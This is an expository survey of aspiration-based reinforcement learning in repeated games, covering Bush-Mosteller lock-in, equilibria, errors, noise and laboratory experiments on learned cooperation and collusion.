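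Bendor, Diermeier and Ting (2003), in *A Behavioral Model of Turnout*, asked whether such learning could sustain turnout. In their model, citizens belong to one of two parties, and the party that turns out more voters wins. Every member of the winning party receives a benefit, whether or not they voted, and everyone who votes bears a cost. Citizens adjust both their probability of voting and their aspiration level in response to their payoffs. Turnout remained substantial even with a million citizens. The model also reproduced some known patterns, such as lower turnout when the cost of voting is higher.

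Fowler's *Habitual Voting and Behavioral Turnout* (2006) showed that the learning rule itself accounts for much of this result. The simulations used a simple form of the Bush-Mosteller rule in which the size of the payoff does not affect the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.1, a citizen's chance of voting rises from 10 per cent to 19 per cent after an experience that favours voting, but falls only to 9 per cent after one that favours abstaining. If both are equally likely, the chance rises to 14 per cent on average. Successes and failures stay roughly equal because success raises a citizen's aspirations and failure lowers them. Everyone's chance of voting therefore tends towards 50 per cent.

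High turnout in this model is closer to a self-correcting equilibrium than to stochastic collusion. It needs no lucky run of matching choices, so a million citizens can sustain it. But it implies that people switch irregularly between voting and abstaining. In a typical run, 98 per cent of citizens had between a 25 and 75 per cent chance of voting.

Real voters are much more consistent than the model's. In a panel survey of the 1972, 1974 and 1976 American elections with verified turnout, about 70 per cent of people voted in all three or in none. Fowler would expect 25 per cent if each decision were independent. In records of six general elections in South Bend, Indiana, more than half of the citizens always voted or always abstained, while the model predicted 4 per cent. This mismatch fits Macy and Flache's finding that drifting aspirations prevent learners from settling into a fixed choice.

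Fowler then replaced the Bush-Mosteller rule with one in which each success or failure changes the probability of voting by the same amount, within the limits of 0 and 1. Aspirations still drifted, but citizens now formed habits, and turnout in large electorates remained high. He adds that psychologists abandoned the Bush-Mosteller rule in the 1970s, partly because it predicted individual behaviour poorly even where it matched group averages. A group simulation can therefore reproduce the overall level of cooperation even if it is wrong about how each member learns. Researchers could detect the error only with records of the same people over time.

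## Mathematical analysis: temporary and final behaviour

Bush-Mosteller learners approach certain cooperation but never reach it, so lock-in is, as Izquierdo notes, strictly speaking impossible. Yet Macy and Flache reported lock-in rates as high as 1 in the two-player simulations, which makes it look as though the locked-in pairs would never defect again.

### What the computer rounds away

Part of the explanation is that computers store numbers with limited precision. In the usual format, the numbers just below 1 are 2⁻⁵³ apart, or about 10⁻¹⁶. In *Is Your Model Susceptible to Floating-Point Errors?*, Izquierdo and Polhill (2006) tested whether this matters for Macy and Flache's model. They ran the Prisoner's Dilemma with A = 2 and l = 0.5 in ordinary computer arithmetic and again in exact fractions, with 1,000 runs of 2,000 rounds each.

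In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, the probability of cooperating rose to 1 − 2⁻⁵² in every run and then stopped. The next reward should close a quarter of the remaining gap to 1, but that is only half the distance to the next number the computer can store, so the computer rounds the result back to 1 − 2⁻⁵². A pair that starts at 0.5 and always cooperates gets stuck after about 120 rounds. In exact arithmetic, the probability would keep rising by ever smaller amounts.

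Rounding therefore creates a resting point that the model itself does not have. This did not affect behaviour in the test, where each learner made the same two million choices under both kinds of arithmetic. By the time the probability gets stuck, the chance of a defection in any one round is below one in a quadrillion. Izquierdo and Polhill conclude that rounding does not significantly affect the model's overall statistics, but that ordinary simulations alone cannot establish its precise long-term behaviour.

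Even without rounding, the reported lock-ins were practically permanent. If two learners with l = 0.5 start at 0.5 and cooperate 100 times in a row, the chance that either of them ever defects again is roughly one in a trillion.

### The chance that cooperation never breaks

That figure comes from the same kind of product as the 44 per cent for fast pairs that start at 0.9. Suppose that both learners in this game start with a probability x of cooperating. Since each round of mutual cooperation closes a fraction l/2 of the gap to 1, the chance that both cooperate again after k such rounds is

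[1 − (1 − x)(1 − 0.5l)^k]²

Multiplying this expression over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on gives the chance that neither player ever defects. Izquierdo and colleagues give a way to estimate this infinite product to any precision. They credit the economist Jörgen Weibull with the calculation, which uses a bound from Bush and Mosteller's 1955 book. The table applies the formula to several starting points and learning rates.

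| Learning rate | Starting from x = 0.5 | Starting from x = 0.9 | Starting from x = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.8% | 44% | 92% |
| 1/4 | 0.008% | 19% | 85% |
| 1/8 | 1 in 140 million | 3.7% | 73% |
| 1/16 | 1 in 17 quadrillion | 0.14% | 53% |

The learning rate l matters so much because a slow learner spends more rounds at each level of risk. If both players keep cooperating, their chances of defecting add up to 4(1 − x)/l over all future rounds. From x = 0.9, this total is 0.8 when l is 1/2 and 6.4 when l is 1/16. Halving the learning rate doubles the total and roughly squares the chance of unbroken cooperation.

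A pair of fast learners has an even chance of never defecting again once its probability of cooperating reaches about 0.92. Slow learners take smaller steps and also have to reach a higher probability for the same chance, about 0.99 when l = 1/16.

### Where the learners end up

These figures are for a single attempt at unbroken cooperation. A pair that fails can try again, and a short argument shows that in the Prisoner's Dilemma with A = 2, some attempt will eventually succeed.

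If two learners with l = 0.5 are equally likely to cooperate, their next choices match with a probability of at least one half, however likely they are to cooperate. Four matches in a row therefore have a chance of at least 1 in 16, and they raise the probability of cooperating to at least 0.68. From there, the chance of unbroken cooperation is about 6 per cent. So at any moment there is a chance of at least 1 in 300 that the pair will match four times and then cooperate forever. If the attempt fails, the next one has at least the same chance. The probability that 3,000 attempts in a row all fail is less than 1 in 20,000, and it approaches zero as the attempts continue. The same argument works for slower learners, although the minimum chance per attempt is far smaller.

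In 2007, Izquierdo and colleagues proved more general results for games with two players and two actions, assuming that aspiration levels are fixed and never exactly equal to a payoff. The proofs rely on a theory of "distance-diminishing" models, in which any given outcome moves two different states closer together. Bush-Mosteller learning has this property. If two learners with different probabilities of cooperating take the same action and receive the same stimulus, their probabilities become more alike.

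Izquierdo's thesis sets out the results in terms of the maximin, the payoff a player can guarantee itself:

- If both players' aspiration levels are below their maximin, the pair converges to a self-reinforcing equilibrium (SRE) with probability 1. When there are several SREs, a pair that starts with mixed behaviour may end up at any of them.
- If both aspiration levels are above the maximin and at least one SRE exists, the pair again converges to an SRE with probability 1.
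- If both aspiration levels are above the maximin and no SRE exists, the pair never settles. In the very long run, however, the chance of finding it in any given state no longer depends on where it started.

In the three social dilemmas, mutual cooperation is the only SRE when both players' aspiration levels lie between the maximin and R. Any such pair of players therefore converges to it with probability 1, whatever their learning rate and starting point. This confirms what Macy and Flache had inferred from their simulations.

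In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the aspiration levels of 1.05, 2 and 2.95 all lie between the maximin and R, so the theorem implies that their lock-in rates, which were 0.14, 0.66 and 0 after 250 rounds, would all eventually reach 1. The differences at 250 rounds therefore reflect how quickly players lock in at each aspiration level.

With A = 2.95, a fast-learning pair that has already reached a 0.9 probability of cooperating has about a 1 in 33 billion chance of never defecting again. A simulation of ordinary length could not distinguish this pair from one with A = 3.05, which has no SRE and will never settle on cooperation, because both would show a lock-in rate of zero.

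### Three time scales

"With probability 1" gives no indication of how long a pair will take. To separate what happens first from what happens eventually, Izquierdo and colleagues borrow three terms from the economists Ken Binmore, Larry Samuelson and Richard Vaughan, who reserve "short run" for the starting conditions:

- The medium run is the period in which the players are still adjusting towards an equilibrium.
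- The long run is the time needed to get close to the first equilibrium near which they will linger.
- The ultralong run is a period long enough for the final pattern of behaviour to be a good description of what the players do.

A pair with l = 1/16 that starts at 0.9 in the Prisoner's Dilemma would typically go through all three stages. In the medium run, its probability of cooperating falls towards the self-correcting equilibrium (SCE) of 0.37 over around 60 rounds. In the long run, it fluctuates around the SCE. It reaches stable mutual cooperation only in the ultralong run, although nothing about the game or the players has changed. With l = 1/2, the stages are too short to be worth separating.

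Izquierdo and colleagues measured the difference by simulating 1,000 pairs at each of several learning rates. All players started with a 0.5 probability of cooperating, and histograms showed how these probabilities were distributed at various times. At l = 1/2, both players in a pair were very likely to have a probability of cooperating close to 1 after 512 rounds. At l = 1/16, the pairs were still clustered around the SCE after 2,097,152 rounds. That many rounds would take more than 5,700 years for two people meeting once a day, or 24 days for two programs moving once a second.

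### When the average path predicts behaviour

The medium run is the easiest stage to predict. A pair that always made the average movement instead of a random one would follow a smooth path, which Izquierdo and colleagues call a trajectory. For two learners with the same probability p in the Prisoner's Dilemma with A = 2, the expected change derived earlier gives the equation

dp/dt = (1 − p)(0.5 − p − p²)

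Here t is the number of rounds, n, multiplied by the learning rate, l. A pair with half the learning rate follows the same path but takes twice as many rounds to reach each point on it.

According to the 2007 results, real pairs stay near this path for a limited time if they learn slowly. For any fixed limit on n × l and any margin of error, the chance that a pair strays from the path by more than that margin within the limit approaches zero as l does. The typical deviation is proportional to the square root of l, so learning four times as slowly halves it. Over longer periods, slow learners spend nearly all their time close to wherever the path leads. In this game, every path leads to the SCE unless it starts at certain cooperation.

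The path starts at p = 0.9 and drops to 0.40 when n × l is about 3.6. The next table compares two pairs at that point.

| | l = 1/2 | l = 1/16 |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds played | 7 | 58 |
| Position on the average path | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Share of pairs that have cooperated in every round | 49% | 0.4% |
| Probability of cooperating in those pairs | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The path predicts the behaviour of fast learners poorly, because about half the pairs have cooperated in every round and are now close to certain to cooperate again. It works much better for slow learners, because almost every pair has had some defections and the good and bad rounds have begun to average out.

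The path also becomes misleading if n grows while l stays fixed. A pair with l = 1/16 typically strays from the SCE by about 0.06, and the safe region around 0.99 is more than ten times as far away. A deviation that large is extremely unlikely at any given time, but a pair that plays forever will eventually make one, and may then never return. The average path leaves out these deviations, so its prediction approaches 0.37 as n grows, although the correct final value is 1.

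The result therefore depends on which limit one takes first. If the learning rate l approaches zero while n × l stays bounded, the pair follows the average path towards the SCE. If l is fixed and the number of rounds n grows without limit, the pair ends up cooperating. The average path fails to predict this second outcome, which Izquierdo and colleagues present as a sharp contrast with other reinforcement learning models.

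The contrast depends on whether learning slows down over time, as it does in the original Roth-Erev model. Izquierdo explains that the average path generally predicts the final behaviour of models whose steps shrink at a suitable rate. Bush-Mosteller steps never shrink merely because time passes. A disappointing round will move a learner as far in the distant future as it would today, so a lucky run can always carry a pair away from the SCE.

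### Nash equilibrium and slow learning

Nash equilibrium still helps predict the temporary behaviour of slow learners. Izquierdo shows that if an SRE is not a Nash equilibrium, the average path leads away from it. For example, the average path leads away from mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma because a player who defects by chance gains from it and becomes more likely to defect again.

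An SRE does attract the average path if it is a strict Nash equilibrium and at least one player can switch actions alone and leave the other satisfied. Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma meets both conditions when A is 0.5, because a player who cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1, while the other gets 4.

At this low aspiration level, where mutual cooperation is also an SRE, slow learning can change where a pair ends up as well as how long it takes. If two learners start at 0.9, their chance of cooperating forever without a single defection is 56 per cent when l is 1/2 but only 1 per cent when l is 1/16. Most of the slow pairs follow the average path into permanent mutual defection. At A = 2, mutual defection does not satisfy the learners, so they always have another chance to reach stable cooperation.

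### How to read a finite simulation

A simulation that appears to have stopped changing may still be in its long run and have yet to reach its final behaviour. The pairs with l = 1/16 looked settled for two million rounds, so someone who saw only those runs could reasonably have concluded that such learners permanently cooperate about 37 per cent of the time. Extending the simulation from one million rounds to two million would have seemed to confirm this.

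Starting the learners from different points is a better check of whether they have reached their final behaviour than running them for longer. When A lies between the maximin and R, the final result cannot depend on the starting point. In the example, pairs that start at 0.5 stay near the SCE for millions of rounds, while 53 per cent of those that start at 0.99 never defect, so at least one group must still be far from its final pattern. Agreement between groups would be weaker evidence, because pairs that start at 0.5 and at 0.1 would both soon gather around the SCE. The starting points therefore need to include some close to each point where the learners might settle.

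Flache and Macy gave their fast learners 250 rounds at l = 0.5 (n × l = 125) and their slow learners 1,000 rounds at l = 0.05 (n × l = 50). Both values of n × l are large compared with the 3.6 it takes to fall from 0.9 to 0.40. The slow runs were therefore long enough to show that learners gather at the SCE, but they could not show whether learners ever leave it. Even equal values of n × l would not have made the comparison fair, because the waiting time for an escape grows much faster than 1/l. Small learning steps delayed stochastic collusion beyond 1,000 rounds in these simulations, but the theorem shows that they do not prevent it.

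A proof that two learners will eventually cooperate is little help in predicting a relationship of a few thousand rounds if the expected wait is millions of rounds or more. For people or firms that learn slowly, the SCE may be the only equilibrium they get near. The theorem also requires payoffs and aspiration levels to stay the same throughout that wait. Over long periods, people's circumstances and expectations change, and each change could move the SCE or remove the SRE before the learners reach it.

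### Learners that keep doing what they just did

Economists had already proved that satisfaction-seeking players can reach cooperation, but for a different kind of learner. *Evolving aspirations and cooperation* (Karandikar, Mookherjee and colleagues, 1998) models two players who repeat a game, each changing its action only if its last payoff fell below its aspiration level. This gives the players inertia, a bias towards their most recent action. Izquierdo and colleagues report that, for a broad family of learning models, this line of work found that mutual cooperation was a common long-run outcome in all three social dilemmas, and in some settings the only one.

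Inertia makes coordination much easier because the players need to cooperate by chance in only one round, rather than in a long run of rounds. Suppose two players have an aspiration level of 2 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each always repeats a satisfying action and switches with probability 1/2 after a disappointing one. After one round of mutual cooperation, both are satisfied and keep cooperating. If they start from mutual defection, they reach this point after eight rounds on average.

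A Bush-Mosteller learner has no such inertia. If its probability of cooperating is 0.2 and it cooperates and earns a satisfactory payoff, a learning rate of 0.5 raises the probability only to 0.4, so it is still more likely to defect in the next round. Izquierdo and colleagues point out that the theorems for learners with inertia therefore do not apply to Macy and Flache's model, which is why it needed separate proofs.

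Theorems with inertia cover changing aspirations, which the 2007 results leave out. In *Reinforcement Learning in Repeated Interaction Games*, Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (2001) studied two players who meet over many rounds and play the game many times in each. Their aspirations stay fixed within a round. The players put more weight on actions that succeeded and try alternatives to those that failed, with a little inertia and small random disturbances added.

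They found that any steady state in which both players stick to one action must give each player at least the payoff it could guarantee itself. In addition, either no other outcome would make one player better off without making the other worse off, or the steady state must be a "protected" Nash equilibrium, in which a player who deviates does not harm the other. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation meets the first of these two conditions, and mutual defection meets the second because a player who switches to cooperation raises the other's payoff from 1 to 4. Each can be the final result for some range of initial aspirations.

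This prediction is less favourable to cooperation than the 2007 theorem, in which mutual cooperation is the only possible final outcome when A is fixed between 1 and 3. Part of the difference comes from the aspirations. *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games*, an earlier summary by the same three economists (Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray, 1998), describes them as inherited from society or evolving slowly with experience. Players who come to expect no more than the payoff from mutual defection have little reason to move away from it, as in the simulations with habituation.

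## The effect of random errors and sampling noise

Without errors, learners whose aspiration levels lie between the maximin and R always end up cooperating. That result assumes that a player who decides to cooperate actually does so. In practice, people sometimes press the wrong button, and pricing algorithms deliberately make random moves to explore. These errors introduce chance, and so does sampling noise. Even when everyone acts as intended, a learner that has seen only a few rounds may misjudge an action's payoff.

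### Learners with trembling hands

Izquierdo and colleagues added errors to the Bush-Mosteller model by giving the players "trembling hands", a term from the economist Reinhard Selten. Each learner has a propensity to cooperate, q, which it updates by the usual rule. It makes its decision according to q, but with a small probability ε it then carries out the wrong action. Its actual probability of cooperating is

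(1 − ε) × q + ε × (1 − q)

With ε = 0.001, a player whose propensity to cooperate is 1 still defects once in a thousand rounds. Two such players produce a defection about once in 500 rounds, and the chance that they cooperate forever is zero. With errors, a pair can therefore leave any state in all three social dilemmas. The 2007 proofs also cover this version of the model and show that the probability of finding a pair in any given state eventually stops depending on where the pair started.

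When errors are rare, the learners are still drawn toward mutual cooperation, because once both are almost certain to cooperate, nearly every round reinforces cooperation. Izquierdo and colleagues simulated pairs in the Prisoner's Dilemma with A = 2 and l = 0.25 for a million rounds at several error rates. The lower the error rate, the more likely a pair was to be close to mutual cooperation at the end.

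Recovery time after a single error depends on the learning rate. With l = 0.5, one defection cuts both players' propensities from nearly 1 to 0.5. With l = 0.25, it cuts them only to 0.75, but recovery takes longer. The slower pair usually falls to the self-correcting equilibrium (SCE) and then needs about eleven matches in a row to escape, compared with about five for the faster pair. In runs with one error per thousand moves, Izquierdo and colleagues saw pairs with l = 0.5 return quickly to cooperation after each breakdown, while pairs with l = 0.25 usually took many rounds.

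A rough calculation from the updating rule gives an average recovery time of about 170 rounds for l = 0.5 and several thousand for l = 0.25. Since errors interrupt cooperation about every 500 rounds, the pair with l = 0.5 would cooperate about three quarters of the time, while the pair with l = 0.25 would spend most of its time near the SCE.

An error rate is thus low or high only in comparison with the time a pair needs to recover. At one error per hundred moves, a defection comes about every 50 rounds, and even the fast pair spends most of its time recovering. For pairs with l = 1/16, which stayed near the SCE for more than two million rounds in the error-free simulations, one error per thousand moves is enough to make lasting cooperation very rare. (Fixation would change these figures, since it protects a long cooperation against single defections.)

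### Which equilibrium survives rare errors

When a game has two self-reinforcing equilibria (SREs), errors can also determine which one pairs stay near in the long run. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if pairs continue to spend a positive share of their time near it as the error rate approaches zero. To apply this definition, one first lets a pair play at a fixed error rate until its starting point no longer matters, and only then lowers the error rate.

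The Prisoner's Dilemma with A = 0.5 and l = 0.5 has two SREs, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Without errors, about 70 per cent of the pairs that started at 0.9 reached mutual cooperation. But when Izquierdo and colleagues added rare errors, their simulations suggested that only mutual defection is stochastically stable.

The reason is that a single error can break up cooperation, while leaving mutual defection takes two errors at once. The table shows the calculation for one error per thousand moves.

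| State of the pair | Error | Frequency | Propensities to cooperate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation | One player defects | Once in 500 rounds | 0.5 for the defector, 0.93 for the victim |
| Mutual defection | One player cooperates | Once in 500 rounds | Still 0 for both |
| Mutual defection | Both players cooperate | Once in a million rounds | 0.36 for both |

After an accidental defection, the defector has earned 4 and is as likely to defect again as to cooperate. The pair has only about a 15 per cent chance of continuing to cooperate without another defection. When a player accidentally cooperates with a defector, the cooperator gets a disappointing 0 and the defector gets 4, so both become even more likely to defect. Even if both players cooperate by accident in the same round, the chance that they cooperate from then on, starting from a propensity of 0.36, is less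 than 1 per cent, so a pair would escape from mutual defection only about once in a hundred million rounds.

Reducing the error rate increases this imbalance. If errors become ten times rarer, a period of cooperation lasts about ten times as long, but a period of defection lasts about a hundred times as long. The share of time the pair spends cooperating therefore shrinks towards zero as errors become rarer. This argument supports what the simulations suggest, although Izquierdo and colleagues left to future work a formal account of which equilibria are stochastically stable.

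The same errors do much less harm when A = 2. Mutual defection then disappoints both players, so a pair that has stopped cooperating cannot settle on any other outcome. As errors become rarer, the pair's recovery time stays roughly the same while its periods of cooperation get longer, so the share of time it spends cooperating approaches 1.

This result relies on disappointment making learners less likely to repeat an action. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (Chasparis, 2025) analyses learners that become more likely to repeat any action they take, with a disappointing payoff only making the increase smaller. These learners occasionally choose at random, observe their payoffs with small random errors, and have an aspiration level that slowly follows their average payoff.

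Chasparis proved that, if learning steps and payoff noise are small enough, the stochastically stable states of such learners are exactly the pure Nash equilibria in a large class of games. These are games with positive payoffs in which players can always reach a pure Nash equilibrium by switching actions one at a time, each to their own advantage. The Prisoner's Dilemma belongs to this class if all its payoffs are positive, because one player gains by abandoning mutual cooperation, and the other then gains by defecting too. The theorem therefore implies that these learners spend nearly all their time in mutual defection when random moves are rare. An aspiration level alone does not make cooperation withstand errors in this game, because dissatisfied players must also change their action.

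Stag Hunt is more favourable to cooperation because mutual cooperation is a Nash equilibrium. Chasparis (2025), in *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A*, describes a version in which mutual cooperation gives each player 5 and mutual defection gives each 4. When the players choose differently, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 1. Learners without an aspiration level may therefore end up at mutual defection, the safer equilibrium. According to *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata* (2018), when learners have an aspiration level in coordination games such as this one, only the equilibria with the highest payoffs are stochastically stable.

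### Learning from small samples

Stochastic collusion depends on sampling noise, because a Bush-Mosteller learner changes its behaviour in response to a single payoff. If two such learners in the Prisoner's Dilemma with A = 2 averaged over very many rounds before each change, they would follow the average path to the SCE and stay there.

*Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation* (Wolfram Barfuss and Janusz Meylahn, 2023) tests whether sampling noise also helps a more elaborate kind of learner. These learners use temporal-difference learning, a standard machine-learning method, and have no aspiration level. Each learner estimates the total future payoff of cooperating and of defecting, and updates the estimate from the payoff it receives and the value it expects from the next round. It usually chooses the action with the higher estimate, but in a fixed share of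 rounds it explores by choosing at random.

The game is a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example with the payoffs T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.2. The learners remember both players' last moves and keep separate estimates for each of the four possible combinations, so unlike Macy and Flache's learners they can develop conditional strategies. Earlier work had found that only three pairs of strategies are stable when exploration is rare:

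- Both players always defect.
- Both cooperate only if both cooperated in the last round ("grim trigger").
- Both cooperate if they made the same move in the last round, whether cooperation or defection, and otherwise defect ("win-stay, lose-shift").

Only win-stay, lose-shift keeps cooperation going despite random moves. After a random defection, both players defect once, and because their moves then match, they return to cooperation. A grim-trigger pair keeps defecting until both players cooperate at random in the same round. If each player explores in 10 per cent of rounds and half of those random moves are cooperative, the pair loses cooperation about once in ten rounds of cooperation and regains it about once in 400 rounds of defection.

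Barfuss and Meylahn varied the sampling noise by changing the number of rounds, K, that the learners play before they update their strategy. With K = 1, they update after every round. With larger values, they keep their strategy fixed for K rounds and learn from the averages, which contain less noise. In the limit of infinite K, the noise disappears, and a pair's starting estimates determine where it ends up.

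Without noise, at most 40 to 50 per cent of starting points led to win-stay, lose-shift, and only when the learning and exploration rates were both low. With batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, more than 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated pairs reached it. These pairs had a learning rate of 0.3, well above the values that worked best without noise, so that is unlikely to explain the improvement. In many other settings, the share was close to 100 per cent.

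The likely explanation is that noise lets learners leave an equilibrium and that some equilibria are easier to leave than others. In the simulations, the shares of pairs that always defected or used grim trigger rose and then fell, while the share using win-stay, lose-shift kept growing. Barfuss and Meylahn present this difference in stability as a hypothesis, since no formal theory of these fluctuations existed. If they are right, the process resembles the way rare errors select an equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma with A = 0.5, except that mutual defection was the hardest equilibrium to leave there. Noise would then favour cooperation only when cooperation is the hardest equilibrium to leave.

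Cooperation had no consistent relationship with batch size across batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, so the results do not show that more noise always brings more cooperation. Learners that updated after every round took around a million rounds to reach high levels of cooperation, compared with around 100,000 for the batch learners, although the two groups also had different learning and exploration rates.

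Random moves hindered cooperation when they were too frequent. Under Barfuss and Meylahn's stability condition for the payoffs above, players who move at random in 10 per cent of rounds can sustain win-stay, lose-shift if they value a payoff in the next round at more than 0.6 times the same payoff now. At 30 per cent, the threshold rises to 0.93. Above about 33 per cent, even players who value the future as much as the present cannot sustain the strategy. But too few random moves slowed learning, so an intermediate rate worked best.

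### When learners cannot settle

Sampling noise can also keep players from settling into stable behavior. *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning* (Galla, 2011) simulates two players who choose between always cooperating, always defecting and tit-for-tat. Each player observes some of the other's choices, calculates what each strategy would have earned against them, and gradually forgets older results. With unlimited observations and a moderate rate of forgetting, the players spiral into a stable mixture of the three strategies. With only ten observations between updates, random errors in their estimates keep pushing them away from this mixture, and they cycle between cooperation and defection indefinitely.

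The size of the cycles is proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of observations, so players need four times as many observations to halve it. The average over many simulation runs still follows the noise-free path closely, so a researcher who looked only at averages would see steady behaviour even though each pair is cycling.

A learner can also have a lot of evidence about one action and hardly any about the other. In *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025) studied learners with no memory of past moves in a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each learner estimates the value of both actions but updates only the estimate for the action it has just taken. It chooses an action more often when its estimate for that action is higher.

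In one run, the two learners started with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 and soon appeared to settle on mutual cooperation. Cooperation collapsed after about two million rounds, and the pair later began to oscillate without end. While both were cooperating, each learner's estimate for cooperation rose towards 15, the value of receiving 3 every round with a discount factor of 0.8. Defecting once against a cooperator would have been worth 17, but the learners hardly ever tried it, so their low early estimates for defection took a very long time to correct. This long phase of cooperation did not occur when the starting estimates for both actions were high.

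Goll and colleagues reproduced the long cooperative phase in a model without random fluctuations, so updating the two estimates unequally often is enough to cause it. Their analysis shows that this cooperation is temporary and not an equilibrium. Approximations in which learners update both estimates equally often do not reproduce the phase and predict that the pair will settle within a few hundred rounds. Two learners can therefore cooperate for millions of rounds simply because they have too little experience of the alternative.

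Differences between learners may help cooperation recover from larger disturbances. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) examines populations that had learned generous tit-for-tat, which cooperates after cooperation and sometimes forgives a defection. In 500 simulations of each type of population, random shocks changed some members' strategies by random amounts. When all members had the same learning rate, none ever returned to cooperating almost certainly after a partner cooperated, whereas every member always did when learning rates varied. More variation also allowed cooperation to survive at lower ratios of benefit to cost, though at some ratios no amount of variation was enough. The shocks changed whole strategies rather than single moves, so the result does not apply directly to trembling-hand errors. It suggests, however, that simulations of identical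 learners, such as those of Macy and Flache, could underestimate how well cooperation recovers in a mixed population.

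## Experiments with human players

Simulated learners follow whatever rule the modeller gives them, so only experiments can show whether people come to cooperate in the same way. Stable cooperation in a laboratory may be deliberate if players understand the game and expect to meet again, so the most useful experiments give them very little information.

### Players who do not know they have a partner

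In the 1950s the psychologist Sidowski seated pairs of people in separate rooms and attached electrodes to their hands. Each person had one button that gave their partner points and another that gave their partner a painful shock, but neither knew they had a partner. Colman, Pulford and colleagues recount in *Learning to Cooperate Without Awareness in Multiplayer Minimal Social Situations* that later researchers dropped the shocks and kept the design, known as the minimal social situation. After 200 rounds, typically about 75 per cent of choices rewarded the partner.

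The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma without greed or fear, because a player's choice never affects their own payoff (T = R and P = S). The formula from the two-player simulations therefore gives a self-correcting equilibrium (SCE) of 0.5. Two players who always repeat a rewarded choice and always change an unrewarded one reach cooperation by the third round. If their first choices differ, both defect in the second round, and both then switch to cooperation.

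Colman and colleagues ran the experiment on networked computers with 85 students, who received 5 pence or nothing after each choice. The students played in ten pairs, five groups of three, five groups of four and five groups of six. In the larger groups, each player's choice decided the payoff of the next player in a circle. Random delays hid the link between players, and every participant described the task as an individual one in a questionnaire afterwards.

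| Rounds | Pairs | Groups of three | Groups of four | Groups of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 57% | 50% | 50% | 55% |
| 51–100 | 59% | 53% | 53% | 56% |
| 101–150 | 65% | 49% | 51% | 58% |
| 151–200 | 67% | 51% | 50% | 56% |

The table gives the share of cooperative choices. The rise in cooperation among pairs narrowly missed significance in a standard analysis of variance (p = 0.09), but a more sensitive time-series analysis confirmed it. The correlation between partners' choices also rose, from 0.12 in the first 50 rounds to 0.42 in the last 50, while the correlation between people in different pairs stayed near zero. Partners were therefore becoming coordinated, as stochastic collusion requires.

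The participants were slow to lock into cooperation. Two Bush-Mosteller learners with l = 0.5 would almost certainly have locked in well before round 200 if they found receiving 5 pence as pleasing as receiving nothing was disappointing. The participants usually repeated a rewarded choice, but after receiving nothing they changed their choice only about half the time. In the model, disappointment drives learners out of mutual defection, and these players showed little sign of it.

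The larger groups showed no learning. This is surprising for groups of four, which would always reach cooperation if players strictly followed the repeat-or-change rule. But people make mistakes, and in a larger group the effects of a mistake have to pass around the circle. A pair that follows the rule recovers from one error within two rounds, while a group of four can need four rounds, and somebody may well make another error in that time.

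In a second experiment, telling players that their computers were linked did not help the pairs, who cooperated in 60 per cent of the last 50 rounds. In a third, players could discuss the task every ten rounds, and pairs reached 80 per cent by rounds 41 to 50. Two of the five groups of three went on to cooperate perfectly after the experimenter revealed, at round 30, that their payoffs depended on one another. Colman and colleagues attribute this jump to insight. A lucky run of matches can also produce a sudden jump, but would not explain why this one followed the announcement.

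The first experiment is the clearest evidence that people can learn to cooperate without intending to, since nobody can reciprocate with a partner they don't know about. However, it involved only ten pairs, and none of the players had anything to gain by defecting, so it cannot show whether people would still learn to cooperate in a real social dilemma, where they would be tempted to defect.

### From competition to collusion in 1,200 periods

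In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms earn most together if they all restrict output, but each is tempted to produce more because that would raise its own profit. In *From Imitation to Collusion* (Friedman, Huck and colleagues, 2013), 72 students played such a game for 1,200 four-second periods, half in two-firm markets and half in three-firm markets. The students did not know how output affected profit, but they saw every firm's output and profit after each period. They changed partners after 400 and 800 periods.

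| | Two firms | Three firms |
|---|---|---|
| Median output, periods 1–50 | 4.54 | 3.46 |
| Median output, periods 401–800 | 0.57 | 2.74 |
| Median output, periods 801–1,200 | 0.28 | 2.08 |
| Output per firm under perfect competition | 6 | 4 |
| Output per firm in the Nash equilibrium | 3 | 2.67 |
| Output per firm that maximizes joint profit | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Earlier researchers stopped their experiments after about 50 periods and concluded that people in this position compete fiercely. Friedman and colleagues also saw fierce competition in the first 50 periods, but output then fell below the Nash level without levelling off there and, in the two-firm markets, came close to the fully collusive level. The students never learned their best replies. Most knew that a firm could gain by breaking a collusive arrangement, but very few recognised that the Nash output was the best reply to itself.

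These results resemble those of satisfaction-seeking learners escaping a bad outcome, but the way the students adjusted their output fits that interpretation less well. At first they copied the most profitable firm, which is always the largest producer while the price exceeds the cost of production. Later they mostly matched their rivals' output. They also tended to keep changing their output in the same direction if the last change had raised their profit, and to reverse direction if it had not. A player needs only their own results to do this, but compares them with the previous profit rather than with an aspiration level.

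Matching requires a firm to observe its rival, and it works much like tit-for-tat. If a firm expands, its rival soon expands too, and if the firm cuts back again, the rival follows. In some markets, one player cut output first, apparently to show the others that everyone could earn more. Players also defected towards the end of the game, whereas a learner near a self-reinforcing equilibrium (SRE) would have kept cooperating.

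The experiment therefore shows that people can move from competition to collusion with little knowledge of the game, but not that they can do so without reciprocity. Hiding the rivals' output and profit would prevent players from matching their rivals and show whether they could still reach collusion by responding only to their own profits.

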